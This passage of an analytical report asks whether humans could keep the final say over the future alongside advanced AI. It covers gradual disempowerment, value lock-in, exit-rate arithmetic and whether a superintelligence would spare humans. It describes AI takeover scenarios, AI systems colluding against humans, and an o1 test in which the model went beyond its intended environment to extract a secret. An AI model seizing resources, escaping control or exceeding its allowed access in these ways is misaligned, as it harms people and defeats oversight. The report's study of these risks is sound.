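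Selection might also act on humans and AI together, if they came to depend on each other so closely that they succeeded or failed as one unit. *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025) raises this possibility. The mitochondria that power human cells are a precedent. They descend from free-living bacteria and have survived for well over a billion years, but they don't control where the cell goes. Humans could likewise survive as part of a larger individual but lose the final say over what it does.

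The debate about feral AI, meaning AI that nobody controls, is mostly about systems that don't do as people tell them. As long as humans control the copying of AI systems, selection works through the choices of buyers, managers and generals, like those the bank's managers made.

### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could lose their influence through such choices even if each AI system followed its instructions. They give two reasons why economies, cultures and states serve people as well as they do. People steer these institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy, and the institutions depend on people to do the work, pay the taxes, fight the wars and pass on the ideas. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that this dependence matters more than deliberate steering, and that people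 overlook it because they have never lived without it.

In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of national output, and workers' pay has stayed at around 60% for over a century. People can reliably buy coffee because they have money, and most have money because somebody needs their work. If AI systems did the work better and more cheaply, that income would disappear unless governments replaced it. Companies that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Employers and students would stop investing in skills that machines were about to acquire, which would make people even less competitive. In one simplified projection in the paper, wages rise at first and then collapse before automation is complete, so rising pay would not guarantee safety.

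Culture has depended on people in a different way, since an ideology that destroys its followers tends to die out with them. This limits how harmful a successful ideology can be. If AI systems wrote, recommended and repeated most of what people read, an idea could keep spreading after ruining everyone who believed it. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and occasionally hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing ended up in the training data of later models, and other companies' models now adopt the character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because AI models reproduce it easily.

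Rulers have needed taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Governments built schools because they wanted skilled workers, and extended political rights partly because they wanted willing armies. Soldiers can also refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government with automated tax revenue, police and armed forces to a "rentier state", which lives off oil or similar income and so has less reason to care what its citizens think. AI could put every government in this position, with a police force that never disobeys.

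Need explains an important part of political history, but not all of it. In 1833 the British Parliament banned most textile mills from employing children under nine and appointed inspectors to enforce the ban. The children had no votes, and the mill owners wanted their labour. Norway had been a democracy for decades before it found oil, and it still is one. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that influential adults campaigned for the mill children, and that Norway still needs Norwegians to teach, police and pay taxes. Both cases are far from a world in which no humans are needed for anything, but they suggest that laws and moral beliefs can outlast some of the interests that first supported them.

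Kulveit and colleagues don't expect the economy, culture and the state to keep one another in check. Tobacco companies, for example, spent decades using their profits to influence both laws and attitudes to smoking. A well-meant remedy in one area can also shift the problem to another. If a government taxed AI profits and paid every citizen an income, that would replace lost wages, but people who used to fund the state would now depend on it. Officials would gain power over citizens just as they were losing their reasons to listen to them.

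*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this and a similar scenario, observes that such accounts assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while humans gradually lose power. This is open to question because the two processes could interfere with each other. If wages collapsed before automation was complete, as in the projection, companies would still need some human workers, who could strike. Voters might also elect a government that stopped further automation. Kulveit and colleagues reply, in effect, that AI companies would by then have plenty of money for lobbying and persuasion. The outcome would therefore depend partly on whether people reacted while they still had power.

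### A shrinking share of a growing fortune

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of economic power shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food, land or energy.

This example of the relative case uses invented numbers. Humans own 90% of the world's wealth, and their wealth grows by 25% a year after they pay for what they consume. The remaining 10% serves no human owner and grows by 30% a year.

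| Years from start | Human share of all wealth | Human wealth (start = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 1 |
| 20 | 80% | 87 |
| 50 | 56% | 70,000 |
| 100 | 15% | 5 billion |

Wealth without a human owner could arise in several ways. Kulveit and colleagues mention AI systems that effectively own themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper that proposes giving AI agents the legal form of companies with human owners, describes a friendlier route. An owner might find it profitable to pay an AI a salary by letting it use some of the company's assets for the AI's own goals.

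In the illustration, humans lose their majority after 56 years. No economy is likely to grow at these rates for a century, and if growth stopped early, the shares would roughly stop changing. The result also depends on the gap between the two rates. At 2% and 3% a year, closer to ordinary growth rates, the human majority would last about 225 years.

By the grades of human-centred future set out at the start, this one has survival and probably welfare. With 15% of all wealth, humans could still buy the farmland they needed, but if their share fell to a tiny fraction of one per cent, AI systems buying land for solar panels might outbid them. The figures don't show whether people would govern themselves, which depends on law, or who would have the final say. Many governments own little of their country's wealth and still tax and regulate the people who own most of it, so a human parliament could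 in principle do the same with 15%, unless money could buy laws. Permanence looks doubtful, because the human share keeps falling towards zero. And if a few hundred families owned the human share, most people would be much worse off than the table suggests.

The reason human wealth grows more slowly also matters. Suppose everybody earns 30% a year, and humans fall behind only because they spend 5% of their wealth each year. After 20 years they would be spending 87 times as much as at the start. They could easily stop falling behind by freezing their spending at that level, and their share of total wealth would then never fall below about 77%. But suppose instead that human-owned companies earn less because people insist on checking the companies' decisions. Saving more would then help less, because the owners could catch up only by giving up the control that their wealth was supposed to protect.

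A tax could close the gap in either case. If a government took 3.5% a year of the wealth that serves no human and paid it to people, the human share would stay at 90%. Humans therefore need not lose their share, provided someone is able to collect the tax.

### Property, agreements and advice

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026), an economics paper, describes conditions under which humans would keep getting richer even after their thinking was no longer essential to production. Physical capital, such as computers and robots, would then become the scarce input that limits growth, so people who owned it could do well. If AI systems respected human property rights, the result might be a dual economy in which humans and AI both accumulated capital. The paper is not a rebuttal of Kulveit and colleagues, and a dual economy is compatible with relative disempowerment.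 But the model does make absolute disempowerment look avoidable, as long as property rights hold.

Kulveit and colleagues had already cited two answers to the argument that owning property would protect humans. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz suggested in 2018 that humans might end up too weak to defend their property rights. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, pointed to the English landed aristocracy, who owned most of what mattered when the industrial revolution began and still lost power to entrepreneurs. Most aristocrats did not have their property seized overnight, and many stayed rich for generations, so property protected their welfare much better than their political power. But the courts, the police and the new owners were all human and had property of their own to protect.

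Armies face the same dilemma as AI companies that race each other. In an example from Hendrycks, generals accept a 10% risk of losing control of AI weapons because refusing to use them would mean certain defeat. A binding agreement would address the cause of the problem by holding all competitors to the same rule. The bank is in a similar position to the armies, and if a law required a human to make the final decision on every large loan, no bank would lose business to its domestic rivals by obeying, though foreign banks might still undercut them all. Parliament did this in 1833, when it applied one rule to competing mills.

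Kulveit and colleagues support rules that require human oversight or limit what AI systems can own, but expect these rules to be mostly stopgaps. The more money a rule costs, the greater the incentive to evade it, and a country that gives up growth to protect its citizens' influence may fall behind one that doesn't. A singleton, meaning a world order with a single decision-maker at the top, could in theory remove this pressure because it would have no rivals. Hendrycks proposes a looser version he calls an "AI Leviathan", in which many AI systems, with human help, band together against any that seek power. He warns that it would fail if one system became stronger than all the rest combined, or if the members colluded against humans. The next section discusses how long any such order could last.

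People could also ask their AI systems for advice. If the systems did as they were told, a voter could ask whether a new law would weaken her influence in twenty years and get an honest answer. Kulveit and colleagues themselves suggest AI "delegates" that would represent people's interests and keep up with machine decisions. They also want governments to track measures such as AI's share of national output and the proportion of major company decisions that AI systems make. Good measurements would be especially useful in the relative case, because general prosperity could hide the loss.

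Advice is better at correcting ignorance than at relieving competitive pressure. The bank's managers could get an excellent warning and still carry on, because they would lose business if they alone held back. But AI advisers that understood everyone's interests could also help people draft agreements, find terms that most would accept and detect cheating. Fishermen have often agreed on quotas to protect their stocks without such help. Whether AI made agreement easier would depend partly on whether enough people wanted to keep their influence, since some would happily give it up for a comfortable life.

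### Inevitable, or what happens without coordination?

Both arguments are conditional, as their supporters largely accept, and none of the works below claims to have shown that humans must lose their place. Hendrycks writes that unprecedented coordination could prevent competitive struggles and "thwart natural selection". Kulveit and colleagues believe it is "currently possible to intervene", although they think no one has a concrete and plausible plan. *How to Count AIs* addresses the worry that its proposal would hasten disempowerment, and replies in part that the remedies for some kinds of disempowerment will be political.

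These arguments establish the availability premise only if we also assume that humans can't coordinate well enough, or for long enough. The record is mixed. The ozone agreement worked, but substitutes for the banned chemicals were available and fairly cheap. The Non-Proliferation Treaty did not get the countries that already had nuclear weapons to give them up. Restraint over AI would probably cost far more than the ozone treaty did, and breaches might be harder to detect than missile silos. Success is therefore uncertain, perhaps even unlikely, but not impossible.

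Timing may matter most, because people need influence to protect the influence they have. At the start of the illustration, humans own 90% of all wealth and would have to impose a 3.5% tax on the other 10%. After a century, others own 85%, and humans would have to win back their lost share from them.

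## Could a human-led civilisation last indefinitely?

Humans might keep the final say through the arrival of superintelligence and the competition that followed, and still lose it later. Bostrom gives a general reason to expect this. He argues that the longer the period, the less likely a technological civilisation is to stay throughout within "the human condition", the band of development below the posthuman level described earlier. Over tens of thousands of years, a civilisation has many chances to fall below that band or rise above it.

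His levels of technology don't show who governs, so the argument doesn't apply directly to human rule. But the same reasoning works for any state that a civilisation can leave, including human leadership.

### The arithmetic of lasting

The exit rate is the chance that a civilisation leaves its present state in a given period, here a century. If the exit rate from human leadership is r₁ in the first century, r₂ in the second and so on, the chance that human leadership lasts n centuries is:

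P(n) = (1 − r₁) × (1 − r₂) × … × (1 − rₙ)

If humans have a constant 1% chance per century of losing the final say, they have a 90% chance of keeping it for ten centuries, but only about a one in 23,000 chance of keeping it for 1,000 centuries. Any constant risk, however small, makes eventual loss certain.

Now suppose the rate starts at 10% and halves every century. The first century is ten times as dangerous as before, but the chance of lasting for ever is about 81%. Humans have an 83% chance of getting through the first three centuries, and all the later centuries together lower that by only two percentage points.

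The chance of lasting for ever is above zero only if the rates add up to a finite total and no single rate is 100%. The sum 10% + 5% + 2.5% and so on never exceeds 20%, whereas 1% added repeatedly grows without limit. Bostrom recognises this condition when he discusses civilisations that keep collapsing and recovering. He writes that this pattern is certain to end eventually unless the chance of breaking out of it falls to zero fast enough.

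A rate can also fall towards zero too slowly. If the rate in each century is 10% divided by the century's number, it is 10% in the first century, 5% in the second, about 3.3% in the third and so on, and the sum still grows without limit.

| Exit rate per century | Chance of lasting 10 centuries | 1,000 centuries | 1 million centuries | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 1% | 90% | 0.004% | Almost 0 | 0 |
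| 10% divided by the number of the century | 74% | 47% | 24% | 0 |
| 10% at first, halving every century | 81% | 81% | 81% | 81% |

With the slowly falling rate, human leadership has no chance of lasting forever but almost a one in four chance of lasting a hundred million years. Even at a constant rate of 1% a century, it would last 10,000 years on average.

Some real things seem to follow a slowly falling rate. According to Lindy's law, the longer a technology or other non-perishable thing has already lasted, the longer it will probably go on lasting. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper about how long signs of alien technology might last, expresses the law as an equation:

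E[X − L | X ≥ L] = aL

Here X is the total lifetime, L is the present age and a is a constant. The left-hand side is the average remaining life of something that has reached age L. If a is 1, something 5,000 years old will last another 5,000 years on average. The yearly exit rate is then 2/L, which keeps falling with age, but too slowly to leave any chance of lasting for ever. If you date human-led civilisation from the first writing, about 5,000 years ago, its exit rate today would be about 4% a century. It would have a one in four chance of lasting another 5,000 years and a one in 40,000 chance of reaching the age of a million. But Lindy's law summarises how things have fared under past conditions, and superintelligence would change those conditions, which could lower or raise the exit rate.

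So the passage of time does not by itself rule out permanent human leadership. Anyone who argues that human leadership will end because enough time will pass also has to show that exit rates will stay high, or at least fall slowly.

### Why AI might bring exit rates down

Governments have usually fallen because rulers died, their heirs wanted different things, officers rebelled, new inventions upset the old order, or neighbours invaded. In *AGI and Lock-In* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that AGI could remove most of these causes. They think an institution built on AGI could faithfully pursue a detailed set of values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. MacAskill summarises and adds to their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025).

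Suppose a world government wanted its constitution to last indefinitely. MacAskill describes how it might go about this:

1. Train an AGI to understand the constitution and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Give that AGI the power to enforce it, perhaps by building every military and police system to obey the constitution and consult the AGI in unclear cases.
3. Store copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident destroys it.
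4. As the working systems learn and change, reload the original AGI to check that they still have the same goals.

He compares the last step to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to ask what they meant by the US Constitution, instead of leaving the interpretation to the Supreme Court.

Digital records, unlike traditions, can be copied exactly. Suppose each copy of the AGI has a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, and engineers compare the copies every year and repair any that differ from the majority. With three copies, the majority can be corrupted only if at least two fail in the same year, a chance of about 0.03%. With eleven copies, at least six must fail, and the chance is less than one in a billion. Engineers who added a few copies every century could easily make this part of the exit rate fall fast enough to satisfy Bostrom's condition. However, the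 calculation assumes that the copies fail independently, and a hacker or a flaw in the original design could affect all of them at once.

Several other developments would make power more durable. Rulers who cured ageing or uploaded their minds would not have to leave power to an heir. Parents and governments might be able to choose the values of the next generation of children or AI systems. Once scientists had discovered nearly everything useful, no new invention would upset the balance of power. MacAskill also expects better forecasting to prevent many of the blunders and natural disasters that have brought down past regimes.

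The remaining threat is outside rivals. A singleton would have none on Earth. Separate powers could also be stable if defence became much easier than attack, because each could then hold what it had. MacAskill thinks star systems might be this defensible, so whoever settled them first could keep them indefinitely. Settlement might begin soon after an intelligence explosion, since a few minutes or hours of the Sun's output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star system in the Milky Way. Two rival countries could also agree on a treaty for AGI systems to enforce, provided each could check that the other's military and police systems were built to obey it, but nobody can yet inspect an AI system well enough to do so.

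MacAskill adds that rulers would not need all these tools at the start. They could secure their power for ten years, use that time to secure it for another twenty, then another forty, and so on. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". If each stage had a 10% chance of failure, the rulers would have about a 12% chance of getting through twenty stages, which would span some ten million years. They would still lose power eventually if the risk stayed at 10% per stage. To last indefinitely, they would need the chance of failure to shrink from stage to stage, which is possible if each stage gives them better tools than the one before.

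The argument assumes that developers have already solved the alignment problem. If they got the AGI's goals slightly wrong, the copies and checks would preserve the mistake. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also make their claim conditional on most of the world's economic and military powers agreeing to set up the institution and giving it the means to defend itself. MacAskill is not confident that any of these events will occur. He estimates that this century will settle about a third of the present uncertainty about how good the long-run future will be.

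Holden Karnofsky, who argued in a series of essays that this could be the most important century in history, has also been cautious about lock-in. In Cold Takes' *Weak point in “most important century”*, he lists it among the weakest points of his own case. He calls his main discussion of societies that stay stable for billions of years "pretty hand-wavy", and says he had only some informal notes by Riedel to support it. *AGI and Lock-In* later defended the idea much more fully, but its argument is still about machines that nobody has built.

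Definitions of "lock-in" also differ, and some don't require permanence. *What is lock in*, a forum post that collects definitions, includes a strict one from Riedel that requires an AGI singleton whose values never change. *AGI and Lock-In*, which Riedel co-wrote, uses a looser one, in which lock-in happens when the range of likely long-run outcomes suddenly becomes much smaller. By this definition, if either the United States or China came to dominate the world, that could count as lock-in even if its system of government changed many times afterwards. Evidence for this looser kind of lock-in therefore doesn't show that any government could last for ever.

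### Could people use these tools to protect human rule?

An AI or a dictator could use these tools just as well as a parliament could. But people who wanted to protect human leadership could make one rule permanent, that humans have the final say, and leave every other law open to change. Germany's constitution similarly forbids any amendment that would abolish its basic democratic principles.

Such a rule leaves it unclear who is in charge if most people one day want to hand power to an AI. If the enforcing AGI stops them, humans don't have the final say on that question. If it lets them, human rule can end whenever enough people vote to end it, so its exit rate can't be lower than the chance of such a vote. People therefore can't have both guaranteed permanence and a completely unrestricted final say. Many would probably accept the restriction, much as they accept laws that stop anyone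 from selling himself into slavery. But the strictest form of human-led civilisation, in which humans keep an unrestricted final say, would always be at some risk from humans themselves.

### A race between two permanent outcomes

A constant risk of losing control leads to certain loss only if humans never find a way to remove the risk. Suppose that each year people have a 2% chance of securing human rule for good and a 1% chance of losing it for good. The chance that they secure it before they lose it is:

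2% / (2% + 1%) = 2/3

Suppose that each year human rule has a 1% chance of ending and a 2% chance of being permanently secured. It would then have a two in three chance of being secured before it ended. One outcome or the other would take about 33 years on average, and the chance that neither had happened after a century would be below 5%. With the 1% annual risk and no chance of being secured, human rule would be certain to end eventually.

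The chance of success depends only on the ratio of the two rates. Halving the yearly risk of loss to 0.5% raises it to 80%, and so does doubling the yearly chance of securing human rule to 4%. If a pause in AI development slowed safety research as much as everything else and so halved both rates, the chance of success would still be two in three, but people would govern themselves for an extra 33 years on average before either outcome.

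These numbers are invented, and the real rates might be linked. An AI system strong enough to protect human rule against every threat would also be strong enough to end it, so building one might raise both rates. "For good" is also a demanding standard, because protection with a one in a million chance of failing each year would last a million years on average but not for ever.

Bostrom describes a similar race when he suggests that the next few centuries could be a critical phase. A civilisation that survived them might have an extremely long life expectancy, because it would have superintelligent help with planning and could spread across several solar systems. But he is discussing the survival of a human or posthuman civilisation, and spreading out helps survival more than it helps human leadership. For example, 1,000 colonies around different stars might each have an independent 1% chance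 per century of dying out and another 1% chance of passing from human to AI control. In any given century, the chance that they all die out is practically zero, but the chance that at least one passes to AI control is 99.996%, and that colony might then threaten the rest. Strong defences would make this much less dangerous, because the other colonies could stay under human rule.

### Would the rulers still be human?

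Even if nobody ever took power away from humans, the people in charge might change so much over a long enough period that it would be unclear whether to call them human.

*Homo sapiens* is a young species. Bostrom puts its age at roughly 200,000 years, and fossils from Morocco have since pushed that back to about 300,000. A typical mammal species lasts one to two million years, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.6 million. Estimates vary. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* reports mammal extinction rates as high as 1.8 per million species-years, which implies an average lifespan of about 560,000 years, and one of 0.4, which implies 2.5 million. The Earth will probably stay habitable for about another billion years. To last that long, humans would have to survive at least 500 times as long as a typical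 mammal species.

These averages don't show that humans will soon disappear. Even at the highest of these rates, the chance of extinction is only about 0.02% a century. The averages also come from animals that had no medicine or stored food and could not deflect an asteroid. Bostrom thinks human inventions are now a much greater threat to the species than natural hazards. Inventions could also change the species far faster than evolution does.

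Curing ageing might be enough to bring about what Bostrom calls a posthuman condition. He calculates that someone who kept the death rate of a 20-year-old would live for about a thousand years on average, which is past his threshold. He also expects drugs and brain technology that would let people adjust their moods, personalities and mental abilities.

To upload a person, technicians would scan their preserved brain in microscopic detail, use software to reconstruct its network of neurons, and run a model of that network on a powerful computer. If this worked, the upload would have the original person's memories and personality. It could keep backups and copy itself in minutes or hours, so the number of uploads might grow very quickly. If every copy could vote, whoever made the most copies would soon control elections.

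People could make these changes voluntarily. Richard Ngo's *The Gentle Romance* (2025), a short story by an AI researcher formerly at DeepMind and OpenAI, follows a lonely man who starts using an AI assistant in his glasses. He later uses software that predicts what he would think after longer reflection, then a brain scanner, and then an implant that can write memories into his mind. When his biological brain becomes the slowest part of him, he and his wife give up their bodies. They merge into a single mind and eventually join a group mind with their friends. He hesitates at several points, but every step makes his life better. Billions of people stay in their bodies or remain separate individuals, though more of them join group minds over time.

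Ngo's story illustrates how human rule could end without a coup, a war or even a decision, though a story is not evidence that this will happen. If 1% of the people who still had bodies gave them up each year, and births only balanced other deaths, a population of eight billion would shrink to about 53 million after 500 years and 350,000 after a thousand. But births might exceed other deaths. The Amish lose some of their young people in every generation and still grow quickly, because those who stay have large families. Similarly, the people who kept their bodies might be the ones who most wanted to, and they would raise their children to feel the same way.

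### When do descendants stop being human?

No sharp line separates humans from what might come after them. Latin gradually turned into Italian, even though parents and children could always understand each other. Enhancement could change humans the same way. Each generation would clearly be the same kind of being as the one before, but the first and last would barely recognise each other.

How we define "human" can settle whether human rule could last. If only people with roughly today's genes and lifespans count, human-led civilisation would end when its citizens cured ageing and raised their intelligence, even if they voted for these changes and governed themselves happily afterwards. This narrow definition would make the availability premise easier to defend, but much less alarming. If every descendant counts, a group mind of a billion uploads would be human, and human rule could hardly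 end except through extinction or an AI takeover.

How much a civilisation can change and still count as human-led depends on what people want to keep. Someone who wants control to stay with beings whose interests are continuous with ours can accept a good deal of change, provided that each generation chooses it freely rather than under competitive pressure. Someone who values the human body, ordinary family life or a normal lifespan will object to much smaller changes. The first person could regard a slow transition to posthuman government as a success, while the second would see it as the end of human leadership. In this report, a posthuman civilisation that takes control of the future counts as a successor, but that convention doesn't settle whether anyone has lost anything.

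### Could people choose to stay as they are?

Bostrom thinks humanity is unlikely to stay below the posthuman level on purpose. He identifies four difficulties:

1. Enough people would have to turn against further development, in a world that has so far found innovation almost impossible to resist.
2. The decision would have to bind every country and every underground movement.
3. It would have to hold for tens of thousands of years and longer.
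4. The methods used to achieve all this could not themselves transform human life. A world that relied on mind control or total surveillance to stop research might already be posthuman.

These difficulties are serious for the whole world. A single community would have a much easier task, but it would probably govern itself without having the final say, like the continent that bans advanced AI in the earlier example. People who want to stay unenhanced and in charge of civilisation have to prevent enhancement everywhere or persuade far more capable people to accept their authority, which would be much like persuading an AI to accept it.

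Even a community that banned every enhancement would slowly evolve. Many adults can digest milk today because of mutations that spread within the past 10,000 years or so. Over a million years, such changes would add up. To stay exactly the same, people would have to compare their children's genes with stored records and use genetic engineering to correct any differences.

### The same risks for any successor

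Some of these threats apply to any civilisation, whether humans or AIs lead it. The Earth will become uninhabitable for machines too, though later than for humans, and the stars will eventually burn out. Nothing travels faster than light, so an order from Earth would take more than four years to reach the nearest star and tens of thousands of years to reach the far side of the galaxy. Because of these delays, a galactic government would have to send its rules out with the first ships and rely on whoever enforced them. Any civilisation might also have rivals elsewhere. MacAskill thinks that if all life on Earth ended, alien civilisations would have roughly an even chance of eventually settling this part of the universe.

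Known physics probably prevents anyone from ruling forever, so a fair test would be whether human rule could last about as long as a successor's.

Values can also drift under any kind of ruler. The economist Robin Hanson, who disputes MacAskill's treatment of value lock-in in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Overcoming Bias), has applied this point to AI. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a forum post by a critic, reports that he thinks nobody can ensure that a future human civilisation would keep today's values either. Hanson expects AI systems to start out somewhat like humans and to keep many human traits even as they become very strange. The critic mocks the conclusion that people should therefore be relaxed about AI, because slow drift over many centuries is very different from machines that kill everyone within ten years. That is a good reply about what to fear, but Hanson's observation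 still weakens the argument from elapsed time, since someone who thinks drift makes human rule impossible can't also assume that a successor would be stable.

A defender of the availability premise therefore needs a reason why human rule is less stable than the alternatives, and there are two good candidates. The first is that humans would have to keep the final say over minds more capable than their own, while a superintelligence in charge would not. Suppose any ruling order has a 1% chance per century of ending through accidents, drift or rivals, and the gap in ability adds another 1% for humans. A successor would then rule for about 10,000 years on average, and humans would still rule for about 5,000. The size of the extra risk depends mainly on the AI systems' goals, as discussed earlier.

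Humans would also probably find it hard to regain control once they had lost it. When one king overthrew another, humans stayed in charge, and if one AI overthrew another, AI would stay in charge. But human control would be less durable than AI control if power can easily pass from humans to AI and hardly ever passes back. Suppose humans have a 1% chance per century of losing control and, once they have lost it, a 0.1% chance per century of regaining it. In the long run, they would be in control only about 9% of the time. If they had died out, they could never regain it. Bostrom similarly allows that a posthuman civilisation might return to a human condition, whereas an extinct humanity stays extinct.

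AI enforcement could remove much of this disadvantage, because a human-led civilisation could also use the exact copies and constant checks that would make a successor stable. Its enforcers would have to be both loyal and very capable, so the technical alignment problem would remain. If that problem can be solved, humans would not have to rely on their own memories and traditions to keep their institutions stable.

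### What permanence would cost

The tools that could protect a good human government for millions of years could also protect a terrible one. MacAskill imagines that Stalin in the 1950s could upload his mind and fill the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Without outside interference, such a regime might never end. A future dictator might not need secret police if he could choose his subjects' preferences before they were born and make sure that they admired him.

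MacAskill also warns that the people most likely to become world dictators are unusually likely to be sadistic or psychopathic. A dictator would never have to hear an opposing view, so he would have little reason to correct his mistakes.

Moral error could become permanent even without a tyrant. In sixteenth-century England, Mary I had Protestants burned at the stake, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Catholic Mass. Each queen believed she was defending the true faith, and neither could bind her successors for long. A well-meaning world government with perfect enforcement in 1700 would probably have protected slavery. MacAskill mentions the physicist Max Planck's suggestion that science usually advances because older generations die and younger ones think differently. If moral progress works the same way, people who lived for ever and designed their children to agree with them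 could end it.

These dangers help explain why MacAskill wants to keep options open. *Better Futures* (2025) argues that humanity has almost no idea what the best possible futures would be like, so committing to a particular vision today would be a great mistake. In an interview that Robert Wiblin published in 2026, MacAskill again warns that making today's best guesses permanent could preserve errors that nobody has noticed yet. He would rather aim for "viatopia", a condition from which society could find its way to a very good future. He suggests that such a society would have little risk of destroying itself, room for many moral views, and careful methods for making major decisions.

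Viatopia would have to last long enough to be useful. In Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia*, MacAskill suggests that it could grow as a dictator's power can, with a short period of reflection giving people the means to arrange a longer one. But keeping the future open conflicts with driving the exit rate to zero, because a society that can correct any mistake can also give up human rule, wisely or foolishly. Even the rule that only humans have the final say could be a mistake, for instance if people created digital minds with strong interests and no vote.

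One compromise would be to make the protection of human rule temporary, like the laws that MacAskill wants to expire unless people renew them. If the term were a century and each renewal had a 99% chance of passing, human rule would last about 10,000 years on average, assuming nothing else ended it first. Each renewal would let people drop the protection if it had been a mistake, but they might also end human rule by mistake, and their descendants could not undo that.

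## If humans lost control, what would be left for them?

If humans lost the final say over the future to AI systems, whether through a sudden takeover or slow competition, they might still survive, live well and run their own affairs. People who care most about those things could find the outcome tolerable or even good. How much humans kept would depend mainly on the AI systems' goals and how much the systems would have to give up to leave humans alone.

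### What would keep humans in existence?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the pessimistic case in *Losing the Future*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their view, the main reason to expect any particular feature of life in the distant future is that "something actively wants it to be there". Many things exist today without anyone's support. Pigeons, for example, live in cities because removing them would be more trouble than it's worth. But a superintelligence would have much better tools and could turn almost any piece of matter to the use it valued most, so less and less would survive just because nobody had bothered to remove it.

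In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares makes a similar point using horses. Their numbers fell sharply after the car arrived, and most of those left are kept because some people enjoy having them around.

Yudkowsky and Soares apply the principle to consciousness as well as to human bodies. IBM's Deep Blue played chess well without pleasure or pain, and their best guess is that a superintelligence could run the universe without them too. They put the chance that it would care about consciousness at "significantly less" than 50%, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still, though they stress that this is a guess. They don't mind how many eyes our descendants have, but they fear a future in which machines harvest the energy of every star within reach and nobody enjoys it.

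The principle is convincing for a civilisation that uses everything it can reach. It is much less convincing for AI systems with modest aims, which might leave much of the world alone because they had no use for it. It also doesn't rule out an AI that would want humans around. The pessimistic case therefore also requires that some superintelligence would want nearly all the available resources and wouldn't care about humans even slightly.

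### A little sunlight

Some enthusiasts for fast AI development think that superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, answers them with a calculation. He imagines that an AI surrounds the Sun with a Dyson shell, a vast layer of collectors that catches all its light. To keep Earth alive, the AI would have to leave a gap. The gap's share of the Sun's output is the area of the Earth's disc divided by the area of a sphere as wide as the Earth's orbit:

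πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

Earth has a radius of 6,400 km and orbits 150 million km from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light.

Yudkowsky compares this with the fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. The same fraction of $170 billion is about $77, and Arnault won't send you $77 just because he can easily afford it. An AI that didn't care what lived on Earth would close the gap, because leaving it open would gain the AI nothing and lose it a little energy that it could use for something else.

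An AI that cared about humans would need very little of the available energy to keep them alive. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so all eight billion of us need about 800 gigawatts, roughly one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. Such an AI could keep humans alive even in a far smaller solar system. The size of the solar system therefore has very little bearing on whether an AI would keep humans alive, and Yudkowsky is clearly right on this narrow point.

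An AI might want the Sun's mass as well as its light. *On Eating the Sun* points out that the Sun contains the vast majority of the mass within four light years, and building computers requires mass. An AI that took the Sun apart could not spare Earth by leaving a gap for sunlight in a shell around it. Soares adds that people who had just built one superintelligence might build another, and that the first might find it easier to kill them than to watch them forever.

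Humans might not be able to earn the resources they need, including sunlight, by trading with a superintelligence. Economists have known since David Ricardo that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. In Yudkowsky's example, two countries each want 30 hot dogs and 30 buns. Trade cuts the work from 26 hours to 25 in the more productive country, and from 50 to 45 in the other. But the calculation assumes that both countries go on existing. It doesn't show that the stronger one would gain more from trade than from seizing its neighbour's land, or that the weaker one would earn enough to live on. After 1920, horses could still pull carts, but their work was often worth less than their feed.

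Yudkowsky's argument that an AI would want all the sunlight is more open to doubt. He starts with a 2024 security test in which OpenAI's o1 model had to break into a program and retrieve a secret. The program had failed to start, so o1 found a badly configured control system, started a new copy of the program and made it print out the secret. Yudkowsky thinks this persistence comes from training on hard problems, and that companies will train for more of it because less persistent systems are less profitable. He also thinks restraint is unstable, because a lazy AI might build a tireless one to do its work.

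But an AI could pursue a task persistently without seeking unlimited resources, just as an accountant can work relentlessly on a set of accounts and then go home. Yudkowsky replies that a complicated AI would probably have many goals, and that a little more energy would always help with at least one of them. This is plausible, especially if there are many AI systems, since only one would need to seek unlimited resources. However, nobody has shown that this must happen, and the other systems might stop the one that tried.

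### Is slight concern enough?

An AI that cared about humans only slightly might spare them, because doing so would take so few of its resources. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, whose takeover forecasts appeared earlier, argues this in a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?* He guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing everyone. A trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and human societies spend far more than that on protecting wildlife, honouring gods that most of their members don't believe in, and many other minor causes.

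Christiano thinks that if an AI kept the planet habitable, the delay in building its industry would matter more than the sunlight it gave up. The delay might be about a month. The part of the universe that a civilisation can reach shrinks over billions of years. On a rough timescale of ten billion years, a month's delay would put about one part in 120 billion of it out of reach.

Training might accidentally give an AI slight concern for humans. In an exchange with Soares under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, Christiano observes that humans care a little about the preferences of those they deal with, even when the others are powerless. Language models learn from human writing and might pick up some of this attitude. Christiano also doubts that most minds have simple, perfectly consistent goals. It would not be surprising if an AI's messy collection of preferences included one about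 the species that built it.

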